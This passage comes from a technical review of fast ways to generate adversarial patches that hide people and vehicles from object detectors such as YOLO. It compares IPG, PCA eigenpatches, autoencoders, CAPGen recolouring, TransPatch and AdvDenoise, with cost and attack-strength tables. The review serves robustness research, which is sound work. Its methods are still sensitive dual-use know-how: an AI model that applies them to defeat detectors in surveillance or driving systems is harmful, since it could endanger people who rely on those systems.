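| IPG | 450 | 3.72 | 90,000 | 13.3 | 0.592 |
| IPG | 350 | 2.99 | 70,000 | 16.5 | 0.584 |
| IPG | 250 | 2.09 | 50,000 | 23.6 | 0.579 |

Lee and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 11.1 by dividing two rounded rates, 0.222 and 0.020 patches per hour. The unrounded rates give about 11.0. The 250-image run is 23.6 times as fast as the standard method.

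Cutting the sample from 550 to 250 images reduced the time by 54% and the ASR by 2.1 percentage points. A small real loss in ASR is likely, but its size is uncertain. The difference is within the 3.75-point spread that Pavlitskaya and colleagues found between random seeds, so it could be due to chance. However, each IPG figure is a mean over 25 patches, which should make it steadier than the result for a single patch. The ASR also falls with every cut, and if sample size had no effect, four runs would come out in this order only one time in 24.

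The standard patch's ASR is 6.9 points higher than that of the 550-image run, a gap larger than the variation between seeds. Each doubling of the data adds about 1.8 points between 250 and 550 images, and about 1.3 points between 550 and 23,453. More data thus appears to bring diminishing returns, even though the standard patch also benefited from longer optimisation.

The experiments do not show how small a sample can be. A patch has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 adjustable values, so with few enough images the optimiser could fit details found only in them. Lee and colleagues report the ASR on test images but not on the training samples, which would show how far this had already happened at 250 images.

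### Where the time is saved

Dividing the running time of each IPG run by its number of image passes gives nearly the same result every time:

| Images per sample | Total hours for 25 patches | Total image passes | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 112.55 | 2,750,000 | 0.147 |
| 450 | 92.96 | 2,250,000 | 0.149 |
| 350 | 74.65 | 1,750,000 | 0.154 |
| 250 | 52.25 | 1,250,000 | 0.150 |

Time therefore grows in proportion to the number of image passes, as the compute formula for the standard method predicts. All the time saved comes from showing each patch fewer images. Poisson sampling, the learning-rate reset and continuing from the previous patch do not speed up a pass, so they could help only by making the patches stronger or more varied for the same number of passes.

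A pass took about six times as long as the 26 milliseconds Pavlitskaya and colleagues needed on a much older card. YOLOv5l6, larger images or slow image loading may each explain part of the difference. Faster code could shorten all the runs without changing the ratio between their times.

The paper does not state how many epochs the standard run lasted. At 0.15 seconds per pass, 49.40 hours allows about 1.19 million passes, or roughly 50 epochs over the 23,453 images. A full 200 epochs at that speed would have taken about 195 hours. If the 50-epoch estimate is right, an IPG patch is trained on 43 times fewer images than the standard patch but uses each one four times as often, and these two differences together give the elevenfold speed-up.

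The standard run took more computation than those in other papers. It was not unusually long, since Lei and colleagues also trained for about 45 hours, but most of the recent attacks on person detectors used between 15,000 and 92,000 passes per detector. An IPG patch trained on 550 images takes 110,000 passes, far fewer than its own baseline but seven times as many as a patch by Yan and colleagues on INRIA. The comparison is rough because hiding all 80 COCO classes may be harder than hiding people. Even so, IPG probably would not make an already short run eleven times faster.

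Each round could probably be shorter too. In runs of 200 epochs, the store study measured how long patches designed to change an object's label took to reach their final success rate. Patches that started as random noise took 127 epochs on average. Those that started as noise in the target object's average colour took 86, though their final success rate was slightly lower (0.243 against 0.258). The attack and the data differ from those in the IPG experiments, but the result suggests that a good starting point saves epochs. After the first round, every IPG patch starts from a finished patch, but Lee and colleagues still gave each one the full 200 epochs.

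Their efficiency score, the number of patches per hour, also does not measure patch strength. Halving the epochs would double the score even if it ruined the patches. Older shortcuts also score well. *Adversarial YOLO* saved ten patches from each one-day run, or 0.42 patches per hour, almost twice the rate of the 550-image IPG run. That study used a different detector, dataset and card, so the higher rate does not show that its method is better. The time each method needs to reach the same ASR would be a more useful measure.

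### Strength compared with random noise

The IPG patches' ASR is 90% of the standard patch's, so Lee and colleagues call the attack performance comparable. But the ASR they report also counts objects that the detector would miss with no patch or with a plain one.

The adversarial training experiment included random noise, which had an ASR of 0.525 on the same detector before that training. If this figure also applies to the main comparison, the standard patch raises the ASR by 0.144 over noise, the 550-image IPG patches by 0.075, and the 250-image version by 0.054. IPG thus keeps about half of the standard patch's gain over noise with 550 images, and a little over a third with 250.

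Another way to express this is the share of objects found under noise that the adversarial patch goes on to hide:

share hidden = (ASR of patch − ASR of noise) / (1 − ASR of noise)

| Patch | ASR | Strength above noise | Share hidden of the objects found under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.669 | 0.144 | 30% |
| IPG, 550 images | 0.600 | 0.075 | 16% |
| IPG, 250 images | 0.579 | 0.054 | 11% |

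These numbers combine results from two tables that may not match exactly. The table with the noise result gives the IPG patches an ASR of 0.621 instead of 0.600, possibly because it used 50 patches instead of 25. That would put their strength above noise at 0.096, about two thirds of the standard patch's. The paper does not give the standard patch's ASR under those conditions, so a proper comparison would require testing noise, the standard patch and the IPG patches on the same images at the same positions.

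Covering part of the image also appears to cause much of the drop in mean average precision. The detector's mAP@.5:.95 was 0.470 on clean images, 0.348 with noise patches and 0.263 with IPG patches, so noise alone produced more than half of the total drop.

The same group's store study found a much larger gap between noise and optimised patches. It also tested 64 by 64 pixel patches on YOLOv5l6 with the same formula for hiding, but the detector recognised 21 kinds of snack and had a recall of 0.998 on clean images. Noise had an ASR of 0.336, while optimised patches reached 0.906 when started from noise and 0.911 when started from plain grey. Small optimised patches can therefore be far stronger than noise on an easier task. On COCO, the detector misses about 40% of objects even without a patch, which leaves less room to measure any attack's strength.

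Lee and colleagues also ran IPG against a version of the detector trained on altered images, some partly covered with noise, to make it less sensitive to ordinary occlusion. The ASR was almost unchanged, at 0.593 instead of 0.600. If the training had reduced the harm from covering, the patterns themselves would have had to contribute more to reach nearly the same ASR, but Lee and colleagues report no noise result for that detector, so there is no way to tell.

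The standard patch is still the better choice for a tester who wants the strongest attack on one detector. IPG is more attractive for producing a large set of patches, provided that the patches really differ from each other and that a simpler method could not produce them with the same amount of computation.

### Two missing controls

Stopping a standard run after 110,000 passes, the number used to train one IPG patch, would show whether small samples are useful at all. Those passes would cover the full set of 23,453 images 4.7 times. The patch would be trained on 43 times as many different images with the same amount of compute, so it might work better on new ones. The learning rate would have to fall faster to suit the shorter run. Lee and colleagues do not report the ASR of their standard patch before the end of its run, and it may have reached 0.600 within the first five hours.

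The other missing control is a set of 25 patches, each trained from its own random start on its own sample of 550 images. It would take the same 112.55 hours, because each patch would still need 110,000 passes. Comparing this set with the IPG patches would show whether continuing from the previous patch helps. Lee and colleagues also give only the mean ASR of the IPG patches, not the ASR of each one in order. If the last patches were much stronger than the first, the method would be building on its earlier work, but if ASR stayed about the same, that would suggest it gains little from doing so.

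Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) did run controls of this kind in *Snapshot Ensembles*, a paper on training neural networks. They trained one image classifier in several cycles, raising the learning rate at the start of each cycle and saving a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. They then averaged the saved copies' predictions. For comparison, they tested restarting the network from random weights at each cycle, and saving copies during an ordinary run without raising the learning rate. All versions used the same total number of training steps. The table gives error rates for one of their networks, ResNet-110, on two standard image datasets with 10 and 100 classes.

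| Training method | Error, 10 classes | Error, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 5.52% | 28.02% |
| Copies saved during an ordinary run | 5.49% | 26.97% |
| New random start each cycle | 6.66% | 24.54% |
| Continued, learning rate reset to 0.1 | 5.73% | 25.55% |
| Continued, learning rate reset to 0.2 | 5.32% | 24.19% |

On the 10-class task, continuing from the previous network was clearly better than starting again. On the 100-class task, starting again did better than continuing with the smaller reset, but slightly worse than continuing with the larger one. Huang and colleagues explain that fresh starts should explore more varied solutions but lose the progress of earlier cycles.

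The same trade-off applies to IPG, and its reset may be large enough to erase much of the previous patch. Adam changes each value by roughly the learning rate at each step while the gradient keeps pointing the same way. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the store study, five steps at 0.2 could turn a black pixel white. IPG patches might then be almost as independent as patches with separate starts, which would help variety but leave little reason to continue from the last patch. Measuring the distance between successive patches would settle this and take almost no extra computation.

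### How varied are the patches?

Lee and colleagues base their claim of greater variety on a plot. They pasted each patch at the same position in the same images, ran the images through the detector and recorded signals from its early layers. They compressed those signals with principal component analysis and then with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The IPG patches spread over a wider area of the plot than the standard ones, and Lee and colleagues concluded that IPG patches cover a broader range of the detector's weaknesses.

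The comparison is uneven. The timing experiment produced one standard patch and 25 IPG patches. If the plot shows those patches, the standard points differ only in the photograph underneath, while the IPG points differ in both the photograph and the patch. The points from even 25 rather similar patches would then probably spread more widely than the points from one. A fair plot would need 25 standard patches, or at least the 25 separately started ones.

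The spread of points on a t-SNE map is also a poor measure of distance. t-SNE begins by calculating how likely each point j is to be a neighbour of point i:

p(j|i) = exp(−D(i,j) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−D(i,k) / 2σᵢ²)

Here D is the squared distance between two points in the original data, and the sum runs over all points except i. The method sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. A point in a tight group gets a small width, and a point in a loose group gets a large one. The method then searches for positions on the map that give similar probabilities, so the two groups can look equally wide there.

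Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) also prove, in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, that data with strongly separated groups and data with hardly any separation can produce identical maps. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance makes the points relatively closer to being equally far apart. But it also multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out, so the map stays the same. In one demonstration, they made very small changes to 200 points that were all the same distance apart, and t-SNE produced strikingly different maps.

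Their proofs concern the separation between groups, so they do not rule out that the IPG patches are more varied. But the proofs undermine another reading of the plot by Lee and colleagues, who take the gap between patched and clean images on the map as a sign that the attack is effective. The ASR is direct evidence of effectiveness, and the size of the gap adds little. The distances between the original signals would be better evidence of variety than the map, and a count of how often one patch hides an object that another fails to hide would be better still.

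Later work from the same group suggests a limit to the variety of IPG's patches. *TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a defence for object detectors, uses IPG to generate training patches because it is faster and, in the group's view, produces more varied patches. Its supplement compares patches trained with the basic attack loss, which look like pixel noise, with patches whose loss also rewarded smoothness and printable colours. A detector trained in the ordinary way on the noisy patches remained vulnerable to the smoother ones. If IPG generated the noisy patches, as the group's description of its method indicates, sampling new images varied the patches within one visual style but did not prepare the detector for another. Changing the loss between rounds might widen the range of styles with little extra computation, since the number of image passes would stay the same.

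More varied patches may also help less than Lee and colleagues expect. In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, training a YOLOv7 person detector on a more diverse set of patches improved only slightly on simpler adversarial training.

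## Reusing finished patches: principal components and recolouring

IPG reduces the computation needed for each patch, but even its shortest runs took 50,000 image passes per patch. Two other methods make new patches from old ones without any passes. Bayer and colleagues mixed finished patches from a stock of 375, but the mixtures were much weaker than the originals. *CAPGen* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the pattern of a finished patch and replaced its colours to suit a new background. Recolouring weakened the patches only slightly in most of the paper's tests, although a later study of a different kind of pattern found that it removed almost the whole effect.

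### How principal component analysis rebuilds a patch

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a collection of similar items by the few ways in which they differ most. Image researchers applied it to faces decades ago and called the results eigenfaces, so Bayer and colleagues call theirs eigenpatches. The method has five steps:

1. Write every patch as a long list of pixel values.
2. Calculate the average patch and subtract it from each one, which leaves only the differences.
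3. Find the pattern along which these differences vary most. This is the first principal component, and it has the same size and shape as a patch. Then find the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and continue in the same way.
4. For each patch, calculate one weight per component, which measures how much of that component the patch contains.
5. Keep the first k components, multiply each by its weight, and add them all to the average patch.

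The rebuilt version of patch i is then

P̂ᵢ = P̄ + λᵢ₁E₁ + λᵢ₂E₂ + … + λᵢₖEₖ

where P̄ is the average patch, E₁ to Eₖ are the components and the λs are the weights. Bayer and colleagues write the formula without P̄, but standard PCA software adds it back.

Suppose three patches have only two pixels each, with brightness values of (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average is (0.4, 0.6). Each patch is this average plus a multiple of one pattern, in which the first pixel gets brighter as the second gets darker. The average, one component and one weight per patch are therefore enough to rebuild all three exactly. Real patches have many thousands of pixel values and differ in many ways, so a few components can only approximate them.

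PCA uses neither photographs nor the detector, so it adds no image passes. But it ranks components by how much they change the pixels, regardless of their effect on the detector. A faint detail that strongly affects the detector may therefore end up in a late component, which the rebuilt patch leaves out.

### How much of the attack survives

Bayer and colleagues trained all 375 patches against the smallest version of YOLOv7. The five training settings differed in the range of patch sizes, the maximum rotation, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs (100 or 125). They then rebuilt every patch from between 2 and 256 principal components and pasted the results onto people in the INRIA test images. They centred each patch in the person's bounding box and made its sides three quarters as long as the box's longer side.

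The detector's mAP@.5 was 0.73 on clean images and 0.74 with plain grey patches, so covering people did not measurably reduce accuracy in this test. The table shows each group's drop below the grey-patch score as a share of the trained patches' drop.

| Patches | mAP@.5 | Drop below grey | Share of the trained patches' drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trained | 0.46 | 0.28 | 100% |
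| Rebuilt from 2 components | 0.63 | 0.11 | 39% |
| 4 components | 0.60 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 8 components | 0.58 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 16, 32 or 64 components | 0.57 | 0.17 | 61% |
| 128 components | 0.55 | 0.19 | 68% |
| 256 components | 0.51 | 0.23 | 82% |

Patches rebuilt from eight principal components keep more than half of their effect. Going from 8 to 64 components adds almost nothing, and the rest of the effect returns slowly as the next few hundred are added. Since 375 patches differ in at most 374 independent ways, 374 components would rebuild all of them perfectly, but with 256 nearly a fifth of the effect is still missing. Patches trained against the same detector evidently have something in common, but a good part of their effect depends on details that differ from patch to patch.

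The results were similar on the stricter mAP@.5:.95, which fell from 0.71 to 0.35 with the trained patches. It fell to 0.51 with patches rebuilt from 8 components and to 0.41 with those rebuilt from 256, which is 56% and 83% of the drop the trained patches caused.

Bayer and colleagues do not report how well the average patch works with no components added, which would be a useful control. If the average patch alone lowered mAP to about 0.65, the first few components would account for much less of the drop than they appear to in the table.

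Bayer and colleagues also varied the number of patches used for the PCA. With only two input patches, the rebuilt versions of all 375 had a mean mAP@.5 of 0.52, a clearly stronger attack than the 0.57 from 64 components of the full set. The strongest patch reached 0.41. The researchers explain convincingly that two patches allow so little variation that every rebuilt patch looks much like the others and, at best, like one of the two originals, so the method more or less copied a good patch 375 times.

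A low mAP therefore does not show that a method can produce new patches. Anyone who wants one strong patch for this detector is better off using one of the originals, which averaged 0.46. Mixing patches is worthwhile only if it adds variety, which mAP does not measure.

### Autoencoders did no better

PCA can only add components together, so in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* the same group tried two neural networks that can learn more complicated relationships. An autoencoder compresses each patch into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the patch from them. A variational autoencoder represents each patch as a probability distribution over those numbers, which makes it easier to generate new patches. The variational autoencoder they tested was also conditional, meaning that it received each patch's training settings as an extra input.

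The study used the same 375 patches as the earlier paper, but its mAP figures are all higher. The clean score on the INRIA test images was 0.96 rather than 0.73, and grey patches lowered it to 0.84. The study gives no reason for the difference, so its figures are comparable only with each other. Shares in the table are again measured from the score with grey patches.

| Patches | Numbers stored per patch | mAP@.5 | Share kept | mAP@.5:.95 | Share kept |
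|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | – | 0.84 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Trained | every pixel | 0.57 | 100% | 0.39 | 100% |
| PCA | 64 | 0.70 | 52% | 0.54 | 53% |
| Autoencoder | 2 | 0.73 | 41% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 2 | 0.72 | 44% | 0.53 | 56% |

The choice of baseline matters more here. Measuring the drop from the clean score would raise the share that PCA keeps from 52% to 67%, because it would count the effect of covering people as part of the attack.

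The differences between the three methods are smaller than the spread among the patches within each group (a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05). The study concludes that the more sophisticated methods have no advantage over PCA. This is a sensible conclusion for anyone who wants patches that take little computation, since PCA needs no training, but it is less conclusive as a test of autoencoders. Each autoencoder had to compress a patch into two numbers, while PCA had 64. The autoencoders' learning rate also fell by a factor of ten every 100 epochs, so after the first 500 of the 2,000 epochs it was a hundred-thousandth of its starting value and the networks could hardly learn any more.

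The conditional version also usually failed to reproduce the patch it had received, and many of its outputs looked alike. The mAP column does not show this failure because the outputs still attacked about as well as those of the other two methods, much like the near-copies from the two-patch PCA.

### Copies, new mixtures and fine-tuning

All these attack tests used reconstructions, which are weaker copies of existing patches. Making a new patch requires choosing new weights, for example at random from the range that the 375 patches cover. The follow-up study did this, but only to produce material for adversarial training, and it does not report how well the new patches attack an ordinary detector. They could be weaker than the reconstructions, because their weights do not belong to any optimised patch.

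Bayer and colleagues also suggest using a rebuilt patch as the starting point for further optimisation, but they did not test this. A patch with half the final effect should need fewer epochs than one that starts as noise, though its initial strength does not reliably predict how many. If the missing half lies in fine details, optimisation may still take most of the epochs needed when starting from noise.

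The closest measurements come from *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, which tested patches meant to change a snack's label. Patches that started from the target's average colour needed about a third fewer epochs than those that started from ordinary noise. Patches that started from plain grey took the longest, averaging 140 epochs.

It is unclear whether a hiding attack would benefit as much. A patch that has to be detected as a particular snack tends to end up in that snack's colours, so starting with them helps. A hiding attack has no target object to take colours from. A rebuilt patch contains far more information than an average colour, but it may not be the kind of information that helps.

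### When does a stock of patches pay for itself?

The 375 patches took 38,750 epochs in total. With the 585 training images that the follow-up study lists, this is about 22.7 million image passes, or as many as 388 separate patches at 100 epochs each. Let F be this upfront cost, c the cost of an ordinary patch and m the marginal cost of a patch made from the stock. The number of new patches needed to recover the upfront cost is

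N = F / (c − m)

With F = 38,750 epochs and c = 100, N is 388 for unmodified mixtures (m = 0). If each mixture needed 50 epochs of fine-tuning, N would be 775. If fine-tuning saved only a third of the epochs, as the better starting colour did in the store study, N would rise to 1,175.

Bayer and colleagues found that mAP was fairly stable once the PCA had at least eight input patches, and optimising eight patches takes only 800 epochs in total.

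| Stock | Upfront cost | N without fine-tuning | N with 50 epochs each | N with 67 epochs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 patches | 38,750 epochs | 388 | 775 | 1,175 |
| 8 patches | 800 epochs | 8 | 16 | 25 |

The two fine-tuning columns are hypothetical, because nobody has measured how many epochs a mixture needs. The column without fine-tuning counts a mixture as equal to a trained patch, although the reconstructions kept only about 60% of the effect at 64 components. Producing more weak patches does not help a tester who needs full strength. Eight patches also provide at most seven independent directions of variation, so new mixtures from a small stock may soon add little variety.

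For someone who already has the patches, perhaps from earlier tests of the same detector, F is zero and any compute saved is a net saving. The PCA takes little compute compared with even one training run. New mixtures will vary in strength, so a tester would want to score them before use. Scoring one mixture on the 288 INRIA test images takes 288 forward passes, whereas training a patch for 100 epochs takes 58,500 forward and backward passes. Scoring 200 mixtures would therefore take less compute than training one patch. To report the best mixture's strength, the tester would then need images not used to choose it.

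The stock of patches is also specific to one detector, and retraining that detector can make it useless. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* tested the 375 patches on networks that the group had trained from scratch using the same YOLOv7 design. On two networks trained on CrowdHuman, a larger dataset of people in crowds, mAP@.5 was 0.84 and 0.83 with the patches, and 0.85 and 0.82 with plain grey ones. On a network trained on INRIA, mAP@.5 was lower with the grey patches (0.61) than with the optimised ones (0.71). If the detector is changed or retrained, the tester would therefore have to check the old patches again and might have to optimise new ones.

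### CAPGen: a patch in a few chosen colours

Recolouring needs only one finished patch, so it takes far less computation upfront. Li and colleagues wanted patches that people would not notice. An ordinary patch is a bright, busy square that stands out against snow or shrubs, and optimising a new one for every background takes time.

CAPGen extracts a few base colours, three by default, from photographs of the place where the patch will be used. It finds them with K-means clustering, which starts with three provisional colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, moves each colour to the average of its pixels and repeats the last two steps until the colours barely change. A snowy field might give white, pale grey and brown.

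The optimiser then has to decide where each colour goes. A pixel cannot jump from white to brown in a way that gradients can follow, so CAPGen stores three adjustable numbers for every pixel, one per base colour. Together they form the colour probability matrix. The colour of pixel (i, j) is a weighted sum of the base colours c₁, c₂ and c₃:

t(i,j) = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃

rₖ = softmax(log m(i,j,k) / τ)

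The softmax turns the three numbers into shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest share dominates. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1, which amounts to raising each m to the tenth power before dividing by the total. If a pixel has the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first colour makes up 99.9% of the mix. With 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the first makes up 74% and the second 26%. Most pixels therefore end up very close to one base colour, and the calculation still has a gradient.

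The rest of the method is the standard optimisation loop with EoT. The optimiser changes the matrix to lower the detector's confidence, while the base colours stay fixed. Li and colleagues ran this loop for 200 epochs on INRIA's 614 training images, or 122,800 image passes per patch.

CAPGen can adapt a finished patch to a new background because it keeps arrangement and colours separate. It leaves the matrix unchanged and replaces c₁, c₂ and c₃ with colours from the new place. This requires no image passes, so an attacker can make a second version without repeating the 122,800 passes used for the first. Li and colleagues call this a rapid strategy but give no timings. It should be very quick, since it only involves running K-means on some photographs and substituting the colours.

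### Testing pattern against colour

Recolouring works only if the detector responds mainly to the arrangement of the colours and not to the colours themselves. To test this, Li and colleagues drew two random sets of three colours and made three kinds of patch with each:

- a random arrangement of the colours, with no optimisation;
- an arrangement that CAPGen optimised from scratch for those colours;
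- a finished patch from the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, recoloured with the new set.

They tested these on INRIA against six detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, two sizes of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested each detector with patches made with access to its own weights. The table gives the mean mAP@.5 over all six, which was 89.47% without a patch.

| Patch | First colour set | Second colour set | Share of the original's drop below grey |
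|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrangement | 82.38% | 82.18% | none |
| Optimised for the new colours | 48.04% | 48.15% | 54% and 54% |
| Recoloured | 22.92% | 26.08% | 95% and 90% |

The original patch lowered mAP to 19.58%, and a plain grey patch lowered it to 81.84%. Recolouring therefore weakened the attack by between 3 and 7 percentage points. The recoloured patches were also much stronger than patches from two rival methods in the same test, DAP (42.12% mAP) and NAP (44.95%).

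Li and colleagues conclude that patterns matter more than colours, mainly because recoloured patches beat the ones that CAPGen optimised for fixed colours. But this comparison does not separate the effect of pattern from that of colour, because both kinds of patch use the same three colours and have an optimised pattern. A colour probability matrix can describe the recoloured patch, so the optimiser could in principle have found it, or something better. Its patch did 25 points worse, which shows that the optimisation went badly.

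The low temperature may be the cause. For the pixel with the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising the second value to 0.4 increases the second colour's share only from 0.1% to 1.7%. Once one colour dominates a pixel, small changes to the matrix hardly affect the image, so the gradient does little to move the optimiser towards another colour. Li and colleagues did not test other temperatures.

The random arrangements are better evidence. They were no stronger than grey, so the new colours have no effect on their own and the recoloured patches must get their strength from the pattern. Colour still matters, because changing only the pattern's colours changed YOLOv3's score by 11 points, from 39.90% with the first set to 51.10% with the second. In another test on YOLOv5, patches generally became stronger as the number of base colours rose from 3 to 93.

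Tests on other data gave similar results. For vehicles in FLIR_ADAS, a driving dataset, the recoloured patch kept 94% of the original's drop in mAP relative to a grey patch, and the patch optimised for fixed colours kept 61%. But on two other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, the optimised patch came much closer to the recoloured one, lowering mean mAP for people to 9.78%, compared with 6.22% for the recoloured patch and 2.82% for the original. The apparent advantage of pattern over colour therefore nearly disappears on detectors where CAPGen's optimiser works well.

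### Recoloured patches on other detectors

A recoloured patch might still work on the detector it was made for but lose its effect on others, so Li and colleagues also tested patches on detectors not used in the optimisation. Their averages include the surrogate model. With YOLOv4 as the surrogate, for example, the averages are 37.99% for the recoloured patch and 38.64% for the original. The next table excludes the surrogate and averages mAP@.5 over the other five detectors, using the first set of colours.

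| Surrogate | Original | Recoloured | Optimised for the new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 57.9% | 56.5% | 75.8% |
| YOLOv3 | 47.3% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| YOLOv4 | 43.3% | 42.0% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 53.9% | 59.7% | 77.2% |
| YOLOv5m | 31.6% | 34.2% | 56.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 69.2% | 72.2% | 70.5% |

Recolouring weakened the patch in four cases and slightly strengthened it in two. On average it weakened the patch by about two points, so most of the effect that transfers between detectors remains after recolouring.

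Recolouring failed completely in one case, which the averages don't show. A patch made on YOLOv5s brought YOLOv4 down to 58.75% in its original colours. With the recoloured patch, YOLOv4 scored 86.36%, slightly better than with a grey patch. The recoloured version was almost exactly as strong as the original on the other four detectors, so testing only those four would not have revealed the failure. Patches made on Faster R-CNN were also an exception. They transferred poorly in any colours, and the recoloured one did slightly worse than the one optimised from scratch.

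Recolouring a stronger patch, from T-SEA, made it less effective, but in most cases the detector's mAP rose by less than two points. The largest rise, from 9.84% to 16.24%, was on Faster R-CNN with YOLOv4 as the surrogate.

The evidence that recolouring makes patches less conspicuous is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the naturalness of the original patch at 1.73, the recoloured version at 4.64 and ordinary textures at 5.86. Li and colleagues also made coats from both kinds of patch and filmed people wearing them in snow and among shrubs. They show examples of both coats evading YOLOv5s but report no success rates.

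### When recolouring fails

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* tried the same kind of swap on mosaics of coloured cells and got the opposite result. The study optimised mosaics in five camouflage palettes and tested them as clothing on computer-generated people. In their original colours, the mosaics lowered average precision to between 0.26 and 0.29. When recoloured in any other palette, they performed about as well as unoptimised mosaics, which gave an average precision between 0.59 and 0.70.

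Changing one colour at a time weakened the attack less. In the study's example, lightening a dark green almost to lime raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17, while making the same green more saturated had little effect. Shifting another green towards cyan strengthened the attack.

The two studies used different detectors, data and measures, and any of these could explain the disagreement, as could the type of pattern. The optimiser that made the original patch in the CAPGen tests could set every pixel freely, so the patch may contain many overlapping cues, enough of which survive a change of colour. For a mosaic, the optimiser could adjust only the positions of the cells, and it chose them to suit one particular palette.

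The choice of colours may matter too. Li and colleagues define the pattern as the relative size of the pixel values, meaning which pixels are lighter or darker than their neighbours. Swapping colours preserves the pattern only if the new colours have the same order of brightness as the old ones. If dark, medium and light become light, medium and dark, the matrix stays the same but every edge reverses.

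Their two random colour sets do not test this. On a scale from 0 to 255, the standard brightness formula gives 73, 120 and 62 for the colours of the first set, and 87, 109 and 59 for those of the second. In both sets the second colour is the lightest and the third the darkest, so if the colours were assigned in the listed order, both recoloured patches have the same arrangement of light and dark. Both sets also combine a strong green with pink, purple or blue, which gives more contrast than most natural backgrounds have. The Voronoi study does not report whether its swaps kept the order of brightness. If some reversed it, that could explain part of the loss.

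Testing this would take little computation. Three new colours can replace three old ones in six ways, and scoring all six versions on the INRIA test images would take 1,728 forward passes. If the versions that keep the order of brightness remained effective and the others failed, the detector would be responding mainly to light and dark. If all six remained effective, the outlines of the coloured areas would matter more than which side is lighter. Either way, a tester with a new background could pick the best of the six with less than 2% of the passes needed to optimise a new patch.

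## Patches from generative models: TransPatch and AdvDenoise

Mixing and recolouring both start from patches already optimised pixel by pixel. A neural network can also generate the patch. The optimiser then adjusts the network or its input instead of the pixels. Some researchers use these generators to save computation. Others use them to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, which can take more computation than the standard method.

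### How a generator changes the optimisation

A generator G with weights w turns an input z into a patch p:

p = G(z; w)

The program pastes p onto the photographs and computes the loss as usual. Backpropagation then continues from the pixels into the generator:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂p × ∂p/∂w

The attacker can train a generative network's weights so that it draws adversarial patterns, or take a network that already draws realistic pictures, keep its weights fixed and search for an input whose picture fools the detector. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. Later papers call this method NAP. Other researchers search a GAN's inputs without gradients, by querying the detector.

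Both approaches add compute to each optimisation step, because the gradient has to pass through the generator as well as the detector. If all images in a batch share one patch, the generator runs once per batch while the detector processes every image, so a small generator adds little. Any overall saving in compute has to come from taking fewer steps or reusing the trained generator.

In the standard method, every pixel follows its own noisy gradient. Training a generator could plausibly take fewer steps because each weight affects many pixels, so changing one weight can alter a whole shape, and the noise in the separate pixel gradients partly cancels out. Searching a fixed generator can find only the patches it can produce, which may not include the strongest ones.

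Reusing a trained generator could save far more compute, because it can produce a patch in one forward pass without running the detector. The number of patches needed to offset the training compute is again N = F / (c − m), with the marginal compute m now close to zero. But reuse only works if different inputs produce usefully different patches, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

### TransPatch

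In *TransPatch*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2022) aimed to shorten the optimisation itself. They write in the abstract that earlier methods train slowly because they update the pixels directly and use a loss function that is not smooth. The researchers instead produced the patch with a generator based on a transformer, a network in which each part of the data can influence every other part, and introduced a new loss.

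The abstract does not specify the new loss. The 2019 loss of Thys and colleagues is an example of a non-smooth loss, because its gradient switches from one box to another whenever the highest-scoring box changes.

Wang and colleagues tested TransPatch against YOLOv4, DETR and SSD on two pedestrian datasets and one stop-sign dataset. According to the abstract, it outperformed earlier methods within the first few epochs and raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 20 to 30 percentage points "using 10% of the training time".

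That wording doesn't make clear how long the earlier methods ran. If they ran to the end, TransPatch was ten times as fast and much stronger. If they also stopped at 10%, the result shows only that TransPatch improves faster early in the run, and the other patches might have caught up later. Stopping early could make a large difference, since some DPatch attacks on Faster R-CNN kept improving until about 90% of the run was over. The abstract also gives no running time for the earlier methods, and published times for the standard method differ by more than a factor of ten.

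Some of TransPatch's gain may come from its loss rather than its transformer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared two losses under the same training settings for *DiffPatch*, which uses a different kind of generator. One loss used the highest-scoring box in each image, and the other averaged the scores of all boxes that closely overlapped a labelled person. Averaging made training steadier and produced a stronger attack earlier. Optimising a patch's pixels directly with TransPatch's loss would separate the effect of the loss from that of the transformer.

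### AdvDenoise: searching around a working patch

Li, Wang and Li (2024), in *AdvDenoise*, wanted to make many patches quickly. They attacked vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 50,000 training images and 15,000 test images. They had noticed that small changes to a working patch often gave another working patch, so they search near one that already works. The procedure borrows from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time:

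1. Isolate the vehicle in the image and try random patches on it until one fools the detector.
2. Add noise to that patch in a series of small steps. At each step, also move the patch in the direction that makes the detector fail, and keep the result.
3. Work back through the series, again following the detector's gradient, and save each patch that still fools the detector. Stop at the first one that does not.

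Each step in the noising phase has the form

xᵢ = √(1 − β) × (xᵢ₋₁ + α∇L) + √β × ε

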